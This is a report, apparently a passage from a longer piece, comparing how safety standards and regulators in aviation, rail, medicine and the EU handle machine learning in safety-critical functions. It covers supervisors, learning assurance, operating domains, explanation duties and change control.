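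Safety also depends on how often the network relies on the supervisor. If the supervisor fails once in 1,000 demands and the network makes a dangerous proposal once a year, the pump will overheat about once in 1,000 years. If the network makes one every day, the pump will overheat about once every 2.7 years. A network that makes dangerous proposals more often therefore needs a more reliable supervisor. This is why TR 5469 puts AI that changes the number of demands at level C instead of level D. Adding a supervisor doesn't automatically solve the problem of a Class III network, because the scheme, strictly applied, has no accepted method for such a network at level C.

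A person can supervise the AI instead, but TR 5469 gives an example of how this may backfire. A self-driving car slows down because of black ice that the driver can't see. The driver doesn't understand why the car is slowing down and takes over. A better explanation from the car might have prevented this, so even a supervised system can benefit from transparency.

### New documents and which ones bind

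ISO and the IEC are preparing a three-part successor to TR 5469, called ISO/IEC TS 22440. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, which contains requirements, as a project in May 2024. Part 2 provides guidance, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, Britain's standards body, and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, ISO/IEC records show. The series covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469: inside a safety function, under the protection of a conventional safety function, and as a tool for designing safety functions.

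The coming third edition of IEC 61508 may also change the advice on AI. Annex A of TR 5469 states that the entry on fault correction is under review for future editions of Part 3, but the 2010 wording applies until a new edition replaces it. The railway standard will probably change less. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment from April, adds guidance on AI tools, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements.

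ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, does not mention AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* took this to mean that manufacturers could use AI, while Analog Devices thought that in theory they should follow the advice in IEC 61508. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles – Safety and artificial intelligence*. It covers hardware faults and design errors in AI components, as well as inadequate outputs when nothing has broken, such as failing to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. It calls for the manufacturer to make a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that the AI is safe enough. This argument can rely on data, tests, architecture and monitoring in use, so it doesn't require a readable model.

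A standard normally becomes binding when a law, regulator or contract requires it. None of these documents is itself a law, and some contain nothing that anyone could be required to do.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 | 2010 edition in force | Contains requirements, which bind through contracts, laws or other standards that adopt them |
| DO-178C | In force since 2011 | Contains objectives that aviation regulators accept as one way to comply with their rules |
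| EN 50716 | In force, with an amendment in draft | Contains requirements and supports the EU's rail directive |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | Only advises |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation | Part 1 will contain requirements for those who adopt it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Contains requirements for those who adopt it |

The railway standard has the closest link to European law of these standards. Genorma's *EN 50716:2023* (2023) lists it as a harmonised standard under the EU directive on rail interoperability, so a manufacturer who follows it can presume compliance with the legal requirements it covers. IEC 61508 was not a harmonised standard in 2021, but *AI at work* notes that engineers often used it as a reference where no harmonised standard applied.

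EN 50716 is a binding standard, but parts of it only advise. Developers must follow the annex containing the table that grades machine learning "not recommended", so they have to justify any use of it at SIL 1 or above. The annex explaining the four unsolved problems is for information only. All of TR 5469 is advisory because it is a technical report, which, as the certification company Nemko Digital explains, offers guidance and good practice without mandatory requirements. A pump maker can't fail an audit for ignoring TR 5469's classes, but also can't use them to excuse a missing trace or test that IEC 61508-3 requires.

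## What regulators ask in aviation, medicine and the European Union

Aviation authorities, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU's AI Act mostly allow companies to use any model but require evidence that it works, rather than requiring a readable model. None of them bans neural networks. Aviation authorities do restrict how much harm a learned model's failure may cause and whether the model may keep learning in service.

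### Authority and criticality in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs and equipment in the EU, divides AI into levels by how much authority the AI has. EASA (2026) describes the levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The examples below are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no user contact and no link to a decision | Sorts engine data for storage |
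| 1 | Helps a person who makes the decisions | Warns a pilot of a vehicle on the runway |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Steers along a taxiway while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Lands a cargo drone |

EASA rates criticality separately, using the same levels A to E as DO-178C. In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA states that it will at first accept machine learning only at level C or below. Roughly, a failure at level C might injure people but should not kill anyone. This limit applies to supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answer for each training example. Models that learn from unlabelled data can go no higher than level D. EASA explains that experience is limited and that there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of its objectives at the higher levels.

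The limit applies to learned models in general, including a decision tree used as trained. Engineers could avoid it by rewriting a small tree as ordinary software, as they could with the pump monitor. EASA also observes that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, which reasons from facts and rules written by people. Strict demands for evidence can therefore influence which method applicants choose, even if no rule mentions methods.

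The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls black boxes unsuitable for safety systems if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. But EASA accepts in its framework that engineers may not be able to fully explain how a black box works, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

### Learning assurance and the operating domain

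Nobody can trace a network's weights back to written requirements, so EASA has introduced learning assurance. This is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data and under disturbance. For a network that warns pilots of vehicles on a runway, the work might go like this:

1. Declare the operating domain, meaning the conditions the network has to handle. These might be paved runways, day and night, at distances of 300 to 3,000 metres.
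2. Collect images that cover the domain, check their labels, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. Choose measures of performance, such as the share of vehicles missed, and train the network.
4. Test it on images it has not seen, and calculate a limit on how much worse it could do in service.
5. Check that small disturbances, such as rain on the lens, don't change its answers.
6. Move the frozen network to the aircraft's computer and show that the move has not made it worse.
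7. Test the whole system against its requirements, then monitor it in service.

Engineers can't trace a machine learning system's warning to the requirement that produced it, but they can show that the warning arose within the system's operating domain, meaning the conditions they had declared and tested. This partly replaces tracing. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest draft guidance, reports that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability.

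EASA wants evidence that the domain has no untested gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one approach it suggests is to divide the domain into small boxes and check the data and the model's stability in each. If engineers divide each of four conditions into ten steps, they get 10,000 boxes. Ten conditions give 10 billion, far more than anyone could fill with photographs. The boxes also cover only the conditions the engineers list.

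The limit in step 4 can come from simple statistics. Suppose the network gets 2% of 10,000 independent test images wrong. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that its true error rate is below 2% + √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 3.2%. Making this 1.2-point margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many images. The calculation works for any frozen model, readable or not, but only if the test images are typical of what the aircraft will see.

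### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at the right time, on how an AI application produces its results. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need technical detail about how the model works. Pilots need an explanation they can use in a few seconds. For the runway network, a box drawn around the vehicle on the camera image would let a pilot check the warning at a glance, whereas a list of active units would be useless to the pilot.

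Choosing a more interpretable model is one way to meet these objectives. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* also mentions heatmaps for vision systems and rules extracted from a network. Rudin's criticism of saliency maps applies to these heatmaps too. EASA's definition requires reliable information, so a developer ought to test whether the heatmap reflects what the network does. Where engineers can't get full insight into the model's logic, EASA expects additional safety measures, so an opaque model is acceptable in principle but requires more work from its developer.

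### A lookup table for the network's mistakes

An extra safety measure can sometimes make the choice of network almost irrelevant. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with simplified open versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance systems, in which a large table contains the correct advice. They trained networks to reproduce the table, ran them on every entry, and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In use, the computer checks this store first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there.

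| | Horizontal manoeuvres | Vertical manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the table | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Entries the networks got right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks and store together | 4.8 megabytes | 223 megabytes |

For horizontal manoeuvres, the store needs to hold only about 7,500 corrections. A less accurate network would need a larger store, but the combined system would still match the table exactly. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the combined system meets several of EASA's verification objectives regardless of how the network is designed.

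The guarantee applies to the table's entries but not to values between them. It shows only that the system gives the table's advice, which could be wrong. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger, so a real system would need much more memory. The method also needs a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for camera images.

### EASA's draft rules

EASA's concept papers are not binding, but for early projects EASA turns their objectives into conditions for a particular approval. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has drawn on the same framework for its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, because it found existing specifications did not adequately cover machine learning.

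Binding rules are in preparation. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. EASA told Halldale that the proposal would limit criticality at first and would not allow learning during operation. Developers would retrain a model offline and introduce each new version through a documented change. The ban on learning during operation makes as much sense for a decision tree as for a neural network.

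A second proposal would connect these general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA's September 2026 paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but not the second.

In June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which includes knowledge-based systems (EASA, 2026). The guidance covers symbolic AI because, although people wrote down its knowledge, a reasoning program draws its own conclusions from that knowledge.

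Proposed Issue 3 would also give some credit for safety benefits. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that an AI system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. Suppose a runway warning system prevents 20 collisions for every one it causes. Certification has traditionally counted only the collisions it causes. The change would move aviation a little closer to London's view that tested benefits should count.

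### The FAA's project-by-project approach

EASA is writing general guidance first, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications and apply existing rules unless they are clearly inadequate. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and limits the first approvals to learned AI.

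The best-known case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower conventional calculation. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, where the pilot makes the decision. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and procedure, and test results against the requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed in writing on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing processes can work for machine learning. However, Cofer works for Collins, and the network performs a low-risk function that engineers could already compute without machine learning.

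The FAA has told industry that it wants requirements, and evidence that the installed model meets them, for six characteristics:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- how large its errors are likely to be
- how much statistical confidence its results deserve
- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

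Engineers can measure all of these without reading the weights, but small readable models make some of them easier to establish. In the pump's decision tree, for instance, anyone can see that the output changes abruptly at a temperature of 0.7 and, below that temperature, at a vibration of 0.9.

### The unfinished joint standard

American and European manufacturers would like one standard that both authorities accept, as both accept DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. The committee is drafting a standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

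According to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition is limited to supervised learning in which training ends before the system is used, and to functions at level C or below. The draft sets rules for how developers handle data and how they train, verify and install the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

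The FAA worries that the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. This concern seems reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a network that misses vehicles at dusk. EASA worries mainly that the standard will arrive too late for the agency's own rules.

In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that it was still a draft on 2 October 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives 31 December 2026 as the new target.

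### Which safety components the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act applies across industries and places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI safety component can become high-risk in two ways:

- It belongs to a product under one of the EU product laws on the act's list, such as those for lifts and medical devices, and the law requires an independent body to assess that product.
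- It protects critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

A network that shuts down an overheating pump could qualify in the second way if the pump serves a public waterworks, but not if it runs a garden fountain.

The act's definition of AI covers trained decision trees, so being readable doesn't exempt a model from these duties. But the act's introduction excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so engineers who check a small tree's limits and program them by hand may have no duties under the act.

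### Articles 13, 14 and 15

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed (providers) must make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them (deployers) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and necessary maintenance. The instructions must describe features that help to explain the output only "where applicable", so a waterworks could use an opaque monitor if its staff knew what an alarm meant, how often the monitor was wrong and which pumps it was unsuitable for.

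Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designs that people can oversee effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Oversight is harder when a monitor triggers a shutdown within half a second, because a person can't review the shutdown before it happens. A person can still examine alarms afterwards and take an unreliable monitor out of service.

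Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions. Backup systems, like the pump's thermal switch, can help provide robustness. The article allows systems to keep learning in use if developers address the risk that biased outputs will influence later training, so the act is more permissive than EASA's proposal.

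None of these articles sets a failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) criticises AI regulation for lacking thresholds that anyone can verify, and presents aviation software as the model to follow. The criticism of the act is fair, since "appropriate" could mean one missed hazard in 100 or one in 100,000. But the paper overstates the contrast with aviation, because nobody can directly measure whether aircraft software meets its numerical targets either.

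### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. A rejected borrower could use this right to get an explanation, which the GDPR already allows in some cases.

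The right to an explanation does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, or systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a regulated product, such as a lift. The act therefore treats decisions about people differently from safety systems, much as the reasons for transparency suggest it should. A borrower can ask for an explanation of a decision, while a worker beside a pump depends on the duties in Articles 13 to 15, which apply before anything goes wrong.

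### Aviation's separate route and the new dates

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules about AI safety components. These requirements include Articles 13 to 15 but not Article 86. EASA's current proposal is part of this process, and it leaves EASA free to adapt the requirements to aviation.

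The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in 2026. The duties for critical infrastructure, lending and the act's other listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A lift maker therefore has until August 2028 to meet Articles 13 to 15, but existing product safety law applies until then.

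### What the FDA asks about medical AI

The FDA also asks for evidence whatever machine learning method a device uses. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. The manufacturer of an opaque image reader can show this with test results.

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published joint guiding principles on transparency for machine learning devices. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They should tell a hospital, for example, if a program performs poorly on children or has never been tested on portable X-ray machines. The principles are not binding, and the words "when available" allow for models whose logic nobody can describe.

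American law favours readable software in one case. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. A short list of rules based on a patient's records might qualify, but software that analyses medical images can't, however clear its explanations are.

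### Approving future changes in advance

A manufacturer that retrains the model in a medical device may need the FDA's permission again. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, set out a procedure for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

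Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it once a year on images from new brands of scanner. Each new version would have to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test scans, wrongly flag no more than 8% of healthy patients, and do no worse than before for either men or women. If a new version failed any test, hospitals would keep the old one. The plan could not allow the manufacturer to turn the program into a lung cancer detector, because that would change its intended use.

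This makes updates predictable only to a degree. Hospitals know what may change and how well each version has to perform, but not what result it will give for a particular patient. As with the bank's retrained decision tree, a new version that makes fewer mistakes overall may make them on different people. A careful plan could also limit how many patients' results change in this way.

Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a continually learning system do not count as substantial modifications requiring another assessment if the provider described them at the first assessment. EASA, by contrast, asks for a controlled change each time.

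### How much device makers disclose

The FDA's public list contained 1,247 authorised AI devices in July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024. About three-quarters were for radiology. The FDA publishes a summary for most devices, and researchers have used these summaries to check what manufacturers tell the public.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the devices' summaries gave test participants' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not give participants' ages. Fewer than half contained detailed results of performance studies. These gaps matter for devices like pulse oximeters, whose errors depend on skin colour.

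A later review, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), scored 1,012 summaries on 17 kinds of information about the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3. Scores rose by only about 0.9 points after the FDA and its partners published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021.

Both reviews cover public summaries. Manufacturers give the FDA more than they publish, so the agency may have had adequate evidence in many of these cases. But a hospital choosing between two devices often can't find out whether either has been tested on patients like its own. Manufacturers could publish this information without making any model more readable.

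### One opaque model under three regimes

Suppose a company has designed a neural network, with 25 million weights, that finds objects in images. It trains one version to warn European pilots of vehicles on the runway, another to stop a European lift's doors from closing on people, and a third to alert American radiologists to collapsed lungs. Nobody can follow any version's calculations. The table lists the main evidence the company would need, under EASA's current guidance for the first version and the AI Act's upcoming duties for the second.

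| | Runway warning (EASA) | Lift doors (AI Act) | Chest X-rays (FDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Declared weather, light, distances and runway types | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Intended patients, users and X-ray machines |
| Data | Correct labels and no gaps in the declared domain | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | Source of the scans and how experts made the reference diagnoses |
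| Performance | Missed vehicles, a limit on errors with new images, robustness | Stated accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Missed and false diagnoses, compared with a suitable existing device |
| Explanation | Technical detail for certifiers, usable warnings for pilots | Instructions that let the operator interpret the output | Clear labelling, with the model's logic if available |
| Human role | The pilot confirms the warning and decides | Staff can monitor the system and take it out of service | The radiologist reads the scan |
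| Changes | Offline retraining and a controlled change | New assessment after a substantial modification | New application, unless an approved plan or a minor change covers it |
| Limit on learned models | Level C or below, with no learning in service | None on the type of model | None on the type of model |

EASA could reject the runway version before anyone examined its performance. If it judged that a missed vehicle could kill people and put the function at level B, it would not accept the network for now. The company might then use the network only as an additional warning, to supplement a conventional system that already provides the necessary protection. Making the network more readable would not solve the problem as long as it was still a learned model.

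In the lift version, no trained operator watches the doors close, so the company would need a safeguard that works without one. An ordinary light beam across the doorway could stop the doors even if the network missed a child's arm. The company would have to test the beam too, since a thin arm might pass above or below it.

For the X-ray version, the radiologist provides some protection, but only if they look carefully at scans the network has not flagged. If the alerts move some patients to the front of the queue, a patient whose collapsed lung the network misses may wait longer than before. The company should measure how long patients with missed collapsed lungs wait, as well as how many collapsed lungs the network finds.
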